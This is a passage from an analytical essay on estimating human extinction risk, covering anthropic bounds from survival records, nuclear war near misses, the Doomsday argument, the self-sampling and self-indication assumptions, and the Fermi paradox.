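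Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed-time model implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (their paper gives 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who allows for that much luck in surviving should allow for as much in developing science early. They also cite evidence that the timing of cultural advances varied a great deal. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

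Thomas thinks the bound never needed this defence. The adjusted likelihood takes it for granted that humans survived long enough to become observers, and measures only what the rest of the record adds. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. What we actually know is that our species has lasted 200,000 years and that observers arose within that time. The probability of both is:

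P(T ≥ 200,000 and S ≤ 200,000) = F × e^(−200,000μ)

F, the probability that observers arise within 200,000 years if the species lasts that long, does not depend on the extinction rate. It therefore cancels out when we compare two extinction rates, and the original bounds return. This is true even in the fixed-time model, where a 200,000-year record is certain at any extinction rate, given that there are observers. But the chance of getting observers at all would have been 1 in 485 million at an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and 99.8 percent at the baseline rate.

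Thomas's analysis relies on his view that an Earthling and a Martian should draw the same conclusion from the same history. People who reject that view can still use the observer models, which leave the bounds almost unchanged unless early observers were practically impossible. Either way, natural extinction risk is very low over a human lifetime.

### The Earth's late formation

Some imaginable disasters would destroy a whole planet, or even the region of space around it. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to put an upper limit on the rate of such events without using the Earth's survival as evidence. They thought that its survival could not rule out even the hypothesis that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years.

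For most of these disasters, researchers could look at other planets and stars instead of Earth. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have gone 4.6 billion years without collapsing into black holes or turning into strange matter, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This check doesn't work for vacuum collapse, which would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another star before it reached Earth.

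Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to set an upper limit on the rate of vacuum collapse. If such events were frequent, few regions would survive long enough for late planets to produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied a simulation-based estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time by the chance that a region survives until then, e^(−time/τ), where τ is the average time between sterilising events. They did not need to know how long evolution takes, because that wait reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor.

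If τ, the average time between sterilising events, were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5 percent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. The figure falls to 1 percent at 1.6 billion years and 0.1 percent at 1.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore concluded, with 99.9 percent confidence, that sterilising events happen at most once per billion years on average. Their one-in-a-trillion limit on the risk from particle accelerators follows from this, since natural collisions that could trigger such a disaster are at least 1,000 times as frequent as artificial ones.

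Their limit shows that the risk in any century is minute, but it does not establish their further conclusion that natural disasters of this kind are "highly unlikely" to annihilate life on Earth during the next billion years. At a rate of one event per billion years, the chance of at least one in that period would be 63 percent.

Thomas objects, as he did to the adjusted likelihood, that Tegmark and Bostrom discard useful evidence in trying to avoid a bias. They take the existence of observers as given and ask only what the Earth's late formation adds. If we use all the evidence, including the fact that our region has lasted 13.7 billion years, the details of planet formation cancel out. The likelihood is then proportional to e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years, and it falls below 5 percent when τ is less than about 4.5, a stricter limit than their 2.5. At the 99.9 percent level, this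 simpler formula gives a limit of about 2 billion years instead of 1.1 billion.

### 81 years without nuclear war

The bound from human survival applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology. For nuclear war, the relevant record begins in 1945. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since August of that year, a span of 81 years by 2026. The formula gives ln 10 / 81, so this record disfavours, at ten to one, only rates above about 2.8 percent a year. The record is about 2,500 times shorter than the one for natural extinction, so the bound is weaker by the same factor.

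| Yearly rate of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2.8% | 10% | 94% |

If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the years without one would therefore not be very surprising, even though a war within the next century would be more likely than not. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* also points out that even a very low yearly chance of war, if it never falls, makes war nearly certain over enough years.

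The starting date is also debatable. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads. That shortens the record to 71 years and raises the ten-to-one bound to 3.2 percent. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, count the Second World War as a nuclear war, so by their count the full record contains one nuclear war.

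All these rates are for nuclear war, not human extinction. According to a post about exaggerated warnings, on the same blog as the essay *Don't Worry*, a nuclear war would probably kill millions or billions of people, although disarmament campaigners commonly claimed that it would end humanity. The years without nuclear war provide no evidence about how likely such a war would be to kill everyone.

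Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Even the lower figure would imply an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious bound for natural causes. But 1962 was exceptional. Hellman estimates the average risk of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, which under the same assumption gives a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000. That is slightly below the ten-to-one bound for natural causes, though still above the rates for typical mammals. The comparison probably supports their conclusion that human activity is now the greater danger, but it relies on a guess about how deadly nuclear war would be.

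A nuclear war that left survivors would leave people who could record it, so observation selection is a poor explanation for the absence of one during the Cold War. The forum post *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* argues that this holds even if a particular person alive today would not have been born after such a war. King George VI had exactly five siblings, and a person who knows this could not exist, with that knowledge, in a world where the king had six. If that person's existence and knowledge explained the absence of nuclear war, they would explain the size of the king's family in the same way. In *The Precipice*, quoted in *Nuclear war anthropics*, Toby Ord writes that selection effects do not seem to have distorted the historical record much, though he adds that few papers have examined the question.

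### Near misses

Because 81 years without nuclear war are compatible with such different rates, analysts have also looked for evidence in the times when one nearly broke out. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which tails means no nuclear war. He argues that we should also ask whether the coin teetered on its edge before landing, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

He illustrates the method with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Because Concorde had made so few flights, one crash changed it from statistically the safest airliner to the most dangerous. Before the crash, its tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate for slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Safety analysts could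 have combined these rates with data on fires in other aircraft and recognised the danger before anyone died.

It is much easier to count the incidents that could have led to nuclear war than to estimate how likely each was to do so. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars. Suppose, for simplicity, that these were the only dangerous moments in 81 years and that each had the same chance of leading to war. If that chance were about 3.8 percent, the probability of avoiding war every time would be one in ten. Over 81 years, that works out to about 2.8 percent a year, which is the bound we already had. Counting near misses therefore adds nothing unless there is separate evidence of how close each one came to war.

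Historians disagree about how close past incidents came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues contrast Lewis and others, who argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close, with Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none had since the Second World War. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to let him fire it. By other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but the submarine was never close to firing. Baum and colleagues decided not to estimate the probability of nuclear war because that would have required too much guesswork.

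Hellman suggests a chance of about 25 percent that the submarine would have used its torpedo, partly because one of the two officers wanted to. If the calmer accounts are right, this is much too high. He also discusses a 1999 confrontation at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it could lead to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman's rough first estimate of the chance that the British general would have agreed is 50 percent, since one of the two men thought the risk worth taking, but two people are a very small sample. He claims only that his overall figure of 1 percent a year is of the right order of magnitude.

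Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) examined crises, false alarms and conventional wars as routes to nuclear war, and put the expected probability of a nuclear war over the preceding 66 years at more than 50 percent. If the risk had been constant, that would be at least about 1 percent a year, close to Hellman's figure. The agreement is only modest support, because both estimates depend on judgements about how easily a crisis could have escalated.

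Estimates of the chance that a near miss would have led to war can seem reasonable individually but be too high when combined. According to the forum discussion *Nuclear war anthropics*, the writer Julia Galef said she would have put the chance of war at perhaps 25 percent for many near misses, but that "it starts to add up". With ten such incidents, the chance of avoiding war every time would be under 6 percent, and with twenty it would be about 0.3 percent. The simplest explanation is that most of the incidents were less dangerous than they seem. Researchers should therefore check estimates for single incidents against the full record of near misses that did not lead to war.

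Spencer Graves, who proposes a similar method, has faced the objection that his probabilities are mere speculation. He replies that people who refuse to speculate behave as if the probability were negligible, which he considers an unrealistic speculation. This is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate.

More formal models can at least separate what analysts have measured from what they have guessed. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) combines fault trees with a statistical model of false alarms that arrive at random. But a list of past incidents includes only the routes to war that events have already begun to follow. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a reliable analysis must in principle describe every way the present could lead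 to the outcome.

### Technologies with almost no record

When a technology is only five years old, survival so far is almost no evidence that it is safe. Even if the yearly probability of catastrophe were 37 percent, there would be about a one in ten chance of getting through five years without one, so the record counts by more than ten to one only against probabilities higher than that. Even this weak bound assumes that the danger has been constant, whereas a new technology usually becomes more powerful and more widespread.

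*Don't Worry* describes a 1940 *Scientific American* article that reassured readers that nuclear chain reactions were not dangerous, because French physicists had tested a large mass of uranium under water and the reaction had died out. The physicists cautioned that the result might hold only under the conditions of their experiment, but most scientists thought it probably held in general. Engineers later changed those conditions by slowing the neutrons down in reactors and by using material in bombs that fast neutrons could split. The essay compares the 1940 article with claims that artificial intelligence is too unreliable to be dangerous. Past safety is a good guide to a new technology only if nobody can change the conditions that made it safe, or if we understand how the risk varies with them.

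Another post on the same blog as *Don’t Worry* distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a situation does, from transition risks, which arise once, when the world moves from one situation to another. The formula e^(−μt) suits state risks such as asteroids. But if the first use of some future technology carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, surviving the years before then would provide no evidence about that risk.

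Some natural risks have changed, so the old record is only partly useful for judging them. A disease that would once have stayed in one region can now spread through air travel, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the natural bounds still limit what one can reasonably claim about such risks. Anyone who thinks that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year must also think that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound. Epidemiologists can examine such a claim now by studying travel, crowding and medical care.

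## The Doomsday argument, the silence of space and the choice of anthropic assumption

The Doomsday argument concludes that humanity will probably end much sooner than the known hazards suggest. It is based on how many people have lived so far, whereas the bounds on natural risk are based on how long our species has survived. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument but never published it, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it at length from 1989.

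### Birth rank as evidence

A person's birth rank is her position in the sequence of all human births. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so everyone alive today has a rank near that number. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, imagines someone who has thought about asteroids, nuclear war and other threats and is still fairly hopeful. Her credence is 5 percent that 200 billion humans will ever live in total and 95 percent that 200 trillion will.

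The argument asks her to treat herself as a random pick from all these people. Her chance of having any particular rank, such as 100 billionth, is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. Her actual rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable if humanity ends early. Bayes' theorem gives her new credence in the smaller total:

(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) = 50 / 50.95, or about 98 percent

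Any rank below 200 billion gives the same result (Bostrom used 60 billion), but the result depends heavily on the ratio between the two totals. If the long future held 200 quadrillion people, the factor would be a million and her credence in an early end would be 99.998 percent. So the more people a good future would contain, the less she should expect it, and the calculation uses no information about what would kill everyone.

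Treating oneself as a random pick is an application of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with everyone who has ever lived or will live as the reference class. SSA is a rule for assigning credence to being one observer or another, and it does not assume that people were actually assigned to centuries at random.

Bostrom supports the rule with a dungeon of 100 prisoners, 90 of them in cells painted blue on the outside and 10 in cells painted red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of her cell should be 90 percent confident that it is blue, and if all the prisoners bet that way, 90 will win. The Doomsday argument needs something stronger, because we already know roughly where we are in history. Bostrom therefore adds a second example, in which a machine creates one person in cell 1 of an otherwise empty world and then tosses a fair coin. It creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100, if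 the coin lands heads, and stops if it lands tails. A person who knows all this but not her cell number seems entitled to give heads and tails 50 percent each. If she then learns that she is in cell 1, which was certain on tails and had a 1 in 100 chance on heads, her credence in tails should rise to 99 percent. The Doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to birth ranks instead of cell numbers.

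SSA is also useful in cosmology. If the universe is so large that every possible observation happens somewhere, every theory correctly predicts that somebody will see what we see, so the fact that somebody sees it cannot count against any theory. Scientists can still test these theories with SSA, which sets the probability of an observation under each theory equal to the share of observers who would make it.

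### Gott's version

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently arrived at a similar argument, which he published in 1993. He assumed that our position in human history is random, rather than starting with credences about how long humanity will last. On that assumption, there is a 95 percent chance that we are in the middle 95 percent of human history. That range excludes the first and last fortieth, so within it the future is between one thirty-ninth and 39 times as long as the past. A species that is 200,000 years old therefore has a 95 percent chance of lasting between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

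Gott illustrated the method with the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969 when it was eight years old. Using a 50 percent range, he predicted that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. But the rule does badly when we know more about something than its age. For example, it gives a healthy one-year-old child a 95 percent chance of dying in between nine days and 39 years.

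The forecast also depends on whether we treat our position as random among years or among people. If we count people, with 100 billion births so far, Gott's rule predicts between 2.6 billion and 3.9 trillion more. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take between 20 and 30,000 years. Both limits are far lower than those the rule gives when applied to the age of the species.

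Gott's version relies on prior credences without stating them. It implies a 5 percent chance that the total number of births will exceed 20 times the number so far. Bayes' theorem with SSA gives the same answer to someone whose initial credence in each possible total is inversely proportional to that total. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* also notes that Gott's method leads to effectively the same conclusions as most Bayesian analyses. Bostrom's hopeful thinker has to include the reasons for her 95 percent in the calculation.

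### The self-indication assumption and the Presumptuous Philosopher

One way to resist the shift from 5 to 98 percent is to say that it leaves out a piece of evidence. That evidence is one's own existence, which under the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours larger populations in proportion to their size. The larger total has 1,000 times as many people, so SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by 1,000 before anyone considers her birth rank. Learning the rank then divides them by 1,000:

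| Evidence taken into account | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | 5% | 95% |
| Hazards and one's own existence | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| Hazards, existence and birth rank | 5% | 95% |

The cancellation is exact whatever the two totals are. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, by the physicist Ken Olum, defends SIA by arguing that we should treat possible observers the same way as actual ones. A possible person is more likely to exist if her species lasts a long time.

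Bostrom and Ćirković reply in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* with the story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times as likely as the first. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this implication as close to a refutation of SIA.

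Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally credible, but he doubts that they do. If a stranger asks for one dollar today and promises to return more tomorrow, people trust him even less if he promises ten million dollars than if he promises ten. Perhaps a theory should likewise start out less credible the larger the universe it describes, which would cancel the effect of SIA. Bostrom and Ćirković answer that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. They also change the story so that both theories describe a universe of the same size and differ only in how densely observers fill it. The physicists then run an experiment that has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, and the result favours the theory with fewer observers. The philosopher started at a trillion to one against that theory, so he is still a million to one against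 it and happily bets that a repeat of the experiment will favour its rival.

Some philosophers still accept the conclusion. Accepting it only to escape the Doomsday argument is hard to justify, because it lets someone settle a question of physics by reasoning alone.

### Adam's deer and the reference class

SSA can also lead to absurd confidence, as Bostrom showed with a story about Adam and Eve. They are the only people, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam would rather not go hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose the ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000 and a child would lead to ten billion people. Adam's chance of being the first person is 1 in 2 if the deer comes, because there will only ever be two people, but 1 in ten billion if it doesn't. His being first therefore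 favours the deer by five billion to one, which outweighs the odds of 10,000 to one against it. Under SSA, Adam should be about 500,000 to one confident that the deer will come.

SSA seems to imply that Adam can control deer by making plans, but Bostrom denies this. He argues that SSA gives Adam reason to expect the deer, and that one can accept this while holding that no strange coincidences would have occurred if Adam had carried out the plan. This reply removes the apparent control over deer but leaves the advice unchanged, and a hungry person who followed that advice would nearly always stay hungry.

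Bostrom and Ćirković therefore reject both SIA and the Doomsday conclusion. In the theory Bostrom later developed, people apply SSA to moments of observers' lives, and the reference class may vary with what the observer knows at the time. Adam need not put himself in the same reference class as his distant descendants. Similarly, if the hopeful thinker's reference class contains only the 100 billion people born so far, her rank is equally probable on both totals and her credence stays at 5 percent, whereas it rises to 98 percent if the class includes everybody who will ever live. Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that the Doomsday argument is inconclusive because it needs assumptions that a person is free to reject. But if she may choose her reference class, and picks one because the alternative leads to an unwelcome conclusion, she is getting little guidance from SSA.

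Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, disputes that the reference class is a real difficulty and compares birth rank with latitude. Suppose a man born in Scotland knows only how many people were born further south than he was. From that number he can estimate the total for Scotland, for Europe or for the world, and each estimate is reasonable for the group it concerns. But he must not pick a landmark because it is close to him. Relatively few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but that is no reason to expect few more, because we can only see the landmarks we have just passed.

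*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* similarly argues that a Doomsday calculation for *Homo sapiens* and one for the whole genus *Homo* are both valid, and that each is about the future of its own group. The reference class only has to be at least as large as the group in question, so a class limited to people born so far would be too small for forecasting the total number of humans who will ever live. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves open what the forecast means for survival. *Homo sapiens* could end because our descendants evolved into something else, which Bostrom's definition does not count as a catastrophe.

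### Tying credence to chance

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, avoids the Doomsday argument's conclusion without relying on SIA or a choice of reference class. As in his later argument about the anthropic shadow, he uses the principle, made famous by the philosopher David Lewis, that people should usually match their credences to the chances they know. In his version, the principle applies when a person's evidence picks out a single individual at a single time in every history she considers possible. Ordinary people are roughly in this position.

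In his example, humanity is equally likely to die out early, after 100 billion people have lived, or to last until 100 quadrillion have. Somebody learns that she is the 70 billionth person. Each history contains exactly one 70 billionth person, so she knows which person she is, and her credence in the early end should be one half rather than the near certainty that the Doomsday argument implies.

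To be consistent, she must have favoured the long future by about a million to one before she learned her rank. Thomas accepts this because here too he prioritises the credences of people who know who they are.

The result resembles SIA, since someone who doesn't know who she is gives extra weight to larger populations, but the reasons differ. SIA treats "I exist" as evidence. The usual motivation for this resembles a story in which somebody fills the world by drawing names from a stock of possible people, and Thomas finds it weak. His own principle also applies to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty wakes on Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with her memory of Monday erased before Tuesday. The principle implies that she should give heads a probability of one half once she learns that it is Monday and, working backwards, one third when she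 first wakes. Dieks (2007) argues that people who answer one third on first waking should find the Doomsday argument ineffective, while those who answer one half should agree that doom is near, though he thinks they are wrong.

Thomas argues more simply, in a footnote, that Bostrom's hopeful thinker reached her 5 percent by considering nuclear war and similar threats, which she could do only because she already knew what period she lived in. If an early end would come from some future disaster, she had already ruled out being born after it, so learning her birth rank should change her estimate little or not at all. A defender of the Doomsday argument has to say that the 5 percent was meant to leave out everything she knows about when she lives, and it is hard to see how anyone could arrive at such a figure.

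This approach covers only chances, but many questions about the future depend on facts that are merely unknown. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a device that will destroy humanity if a certain unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and secure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. If we start by treating even and odd as equally likely and then update on our early birth rank, we become almost certain that the digit is even, which seems unreasonable. Thomas can reply that we already know where we are in history when we judge them equally likely, so there is nothing left to update on. That seems right as a description of how people judge, but Lewis's principle, which concerns chances, does not require it here.

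Thomas considers duplicates a more serious problem. In a large enough universe, there may be distant people whose evidence exactly matches our own. Our evidence would then not single anyone out, and his principle implies that we should favour hypotheses with more of these copies, which he accepts. His view therefore faces the Presumptuous Philosopher problem again, at least for theories that differ in how many copies of us they contain.

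### How the observer came to be chosen

*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) traces much of the dispute to an unstated step. Suppose a prison has two cellblocks, one with cells numbered 1 and 2 and the other with cells numbered 1 to 6. A prisoner learns that her cell is number 2. Each block has one such cell, so the chance that she is in the small block is 1 in 2. Now suppose one urn holds balls numbered 1 and 2 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 6. Somebody picks an urn at random, draws a ball from it and gets number 2. The chance that it came from the small urn is 3 in 4, because a draw from the small urn gives a 2 half the time and a draw from the large one only a sixth of the time.

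The numbers are the same in both cases, but the urn example has an extra selection step. Garisto calls the prisoner's situation a "Be" and the ball's a "Pick", and finds that the Doomsday shift generally arises only from a Pick. The argument rests on the unstated assumption that something first selects one world and then picks a person from it. Garisto finds no Doomsday effect without adding assumptions that he considers somewhat unreasonable.

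Garisto's distinction also explains why Adam's reasoning looks so foolish. In a universe with 10,000 separate Edens, only one Adam would get his deer, and under SSA each Adam would calculate his chance as 1 in 10,000. The strange confidence appears only when there is a single Eden with two possible histories. Humanity's future seems to be like the single Eden, because only one of the short and long futures will exist, whereas both cellblocks do. Garisto identifies the assumption that makes the difference, but a defender of the Doomsday argument can still make that assumption.

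*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* isolates the same assumption in a formula. The evidence is that a particular person, Alice, exists and that we are analysing her data. If Alice's birth rank is part of who she is, her chance of existing is the same tiny number for every total population N at least as large as her rank. The chance of selecting her from everyone who exists is then 1/N. This selection factor produces the whole Doomsday shift towards smaller N, and an older method that considers only whether Alice exists produces no shift.

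The paper keeps the factor because dropping it gives bad results in other problems. Suppose Alice has lived her whole life in a jail cell and does not know at first whether life arises on nearly every suitable planet or on almost none. Under the older method, she would become 99.9 percent confident that more than one such planet in 1,000 has life, using only the fact that she exists. Anyone who drops the factor to escape the Doomsday argument therefore has to accept the Presumptuous Philosopher's style of reasoning about life on other planets.

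Simpson claims that the Doomsday argument holds under both SSA and SIA if we consider many inhabited planets together. He calculates even odds that humanity will have no more births in future than it has had already, and puts the risk of a global catastrophe at about 0.2 percent a year, or 18 percent over a century. But the result depends on what he holds constant. Suppose civilisations have either 10 members each or 1,000 each, and an observer finds that she was the fifth in hers. If the total number of observers is fixed at a million, there are 100,000 fifth-born observers if civilisations are small and 1,000 if they are large, which favours small civilisations by 100 to 1. If the number of inhabited planets is instead fixed at 1,000, there are 1,000 fifth-born observers whatever the size of civilisations, and she has no reason under SIA to expect a small one. Simpson's calculation treats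 the total number of observers as independent of civilisations' typical size. Holding the number of inhabited planets constant seems more natural, because a planet doesn't become more likely to produce life when civilisations elsewhere die young.

### The silence of space

The choice between these assumptions also affects what we should infer from the absence of visible alien civilisations. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, and some Sun-like stars are billions of years older than the Sun. A civilisation that wanted to settle the whole galaxy could probably do it in less than a billion years, yet astronomers see no sign that any has. People call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked in 1950 where everybody was.

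The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 1998 essay, *The Great Filter*, that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be extremely improbable. The steps include the origin of life, complex cells, intelligence and any still ahead of us. If the galaxy has a billion suitable planets and one in 1,000 reaches our stage, a million civilisations like ours have arisen, and the silence of space suggests that hardly any of them went on to spread. We would like the improbable step to be behind us, because if only one planet in a billion reaches our stage, the silence is no evidence against our own prospects.

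This is why Bostrom, in his 2008 essay *Where Are They?*, hoped that explorers would find no life on Mars. If life had begun independently on two planets around one star, its origin could hardly be the improbable step. Suppose someone assigns a 60 percent probability to the filter being the origin of life, 30 percent to it lying between simple life and us, and 10 percent to it being ahead of us. Ruling out the origin of life would raise the last probability to 25 percent, and finding complex animals would raise it further. The inference holds only if life on Mars began separately, and meteorites might have carried microbes between Mars and Earth.

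The Earth's history offers some weak evidence about where the filter is. Life appeared within about half a billion years of the planet's formation, which seems to show that it starts easily, but *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* concludes that life could still be very rare. If life almost never arises, then on the few planets where it does, it is about equally likely to begin at any time. The chance that it began in the first half-billion of 4.5 billion years would be about one in nine, which is not very surprising. The paper also mentions that humans seem to have appeared late in the period when the Earth can support life. This is weak evidence that the step from life to intelligence is hard, and so that part of the filter is behind us.

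In 2010, Katja Grace argued that under SIA, the silence of space is evidence for a late filter, meaning that most civilisations that reach our stage fail afterwards. A galaxy in which one planet reaches our stage would look empty from here, and so would a galaxy in which a million do and almost all of them then fail. The second has a million times as many people in our position, so SIA multiplies the odds in its favour by a million. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the late filter should end up with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of it. SIA therefore cancels the argument from birth rank but gives a different reason to expect that our civilisation will fail.

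Adopting SSA does not avoid the problem. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum supposes that 10 percent of existing civilisations have filled their galaxies and that each has a billion times as many members as ours. All but one in 100 million observers would then belong to a large civilisation, and we should be astonished to find that we don't. Olum infers that something is badly wrong with either this way of reasoning or our picture of how civilisations develop. Perhaps almost no civilisations grow large, but he finds it hard to believe that fewer than one in a billion would, unless many obstacles combine, such as nuclear war, later technologies and a lack of interest in expanding.

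A late filter could be something other than extinction. Interstellar travel might be impossible for some undiscovered reason, or civilisations might prefer to stay at home. Olum also considers that advanced civilisations might consist of very few individuals, which would explain why a typical observer is not in one. These explanations fit both the silence and our existence, so even someone who accepts Grace's reasoning cannot derive a probability of human extinction from it.

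In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) question whether the silence of space needs explaining. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a best guess for each factor, such as the share of planets with life. In a simplified example, each of nine factors lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation per star, or 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. If each factor varies over its whole range, the average is still 100, but about 21 percent of the possible galaxies are empty. A few very small factors can leave a galaxy empty, while a minority of crowded galaxies keeps the average high.

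The uncertainty about the origin of life is far wider than this, because nobody knows the mechanism. Sandberg and his co-authors used ranges from the scientific literature and their own judgement, took account of the silence, and put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 percent. On these estimates, the silence is mostly evidence for early obstacles and gives little reason to expect a disaster ahead. The figures are only as reliable as the ranges, but much narrower ranges would be hard to defend.

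SIA would remove this reassurance because it gives very little weight to the possibility that life is rare, just as it made Alice confident in her cell that life is common. Grace's warning is therefore only as strong as the case for SIA. Thomas's principle may not preserve the reassurance either, since he accepts that hypotheses with more copies of us deserve more credence, and a galaxy with a million civilisations at our stage has more chances to contain copies.

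Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument bears on extinction risk in a similar way. He reasoned that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, nearly all that could run such simulations choose not to, or most people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Somebody who expects advanced civilisations to run these simulations, but doubts that she is in one, should therefore think it more likely that humanity will die out early. Somebody who concludes that she is in one faces a different danger, that whoever runs the simulation will stop it. The argument doesn't give a probability for either outcome, and it relies on an assumption related to SSA, that people should regard themselves as typical of everyone with similar experiences.

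### What estimate to use

Given this disagreement, a cautious person might average over the assumptions. If she is 90 percent confident that the Doomsday shift is a mistake and 10 percent confident that it is right, her credence in the smaller total becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 98, or about 14 percent. That is nearly triple the 5 percent she would assign without the shift.

The average is less meaningful than it looks, because it is unclear what fact would make SSA correct. By contrast, when researchers allow for the chance that a physics calculation is wrong, there is a fact about the collider that the calculation may have missed. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that no way of dividing one's credence among purely self-locating possibilities is rationally compelling, and asks what authority SSA has as a rule of method if neither reason nor experiment supports it. This criticism does not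 apply to ordinary sampling. A driver who treats herself as a random motorist to work out which lane is probably faster relies on facts about traffic, whereas nobody has comparable facts about a population that includes everyone not yet born.

Other arguments from our place in history can hold even if the original Doomsday argument fails. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines one based on the idea that we are very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live. The people who brought humanity safely through the present century will have been extraordinarily important if it has a vast future, but not if it ends soon. Mogensen argues that this reasoning doesn't share the Doomsday argument's crucial flaw, though he thinks people can still resist it.

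For practical purposes, the best starting point is still an estimate based on the hazards themselves. In the simple example, SIA returns the hopeful thinker's estimate to 5 percent, as does SSA with a narrow reference class. Thomas's principle does the same wherever the 5 percent is a known chance. Dieks says that the Doomsday argument concerns shifts in probability, and that we can learn what the probabilities are only from experience. Anyone who raises her estimate because of the argument should say so and also give the estimate without it, since readers who reject SSA will need that figure.

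The disagreement also affects how much good prevention seems to do. Suppose a safety programme would halve the hazard in Bostrom's example, from 5 to 2.5 percent. On the ordinary estimate, it would add 2.5 percentage points to humanity's chance of a long future. Under the Doomsday shift, that chance would rise from 1.9 to 3.8 percent, a gain of 1.9 points, so the programme would do nearly as much good. But if the long future would contain 200 quadrillion people, the gain under the Doomsday shift would fall to about 0.002 points, while the ordinary estimate would still be 2.5.

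## Whether extinction is bad beyond the deaths it causes

The value of preventing extinction also depends on what would be lost. A disaster that killed everyone would be terrible for its eight billion victims, but philosophers disagree about whether it would also matter that nobody came after them.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the larger difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he considered the difference between the two wars "very much greater".

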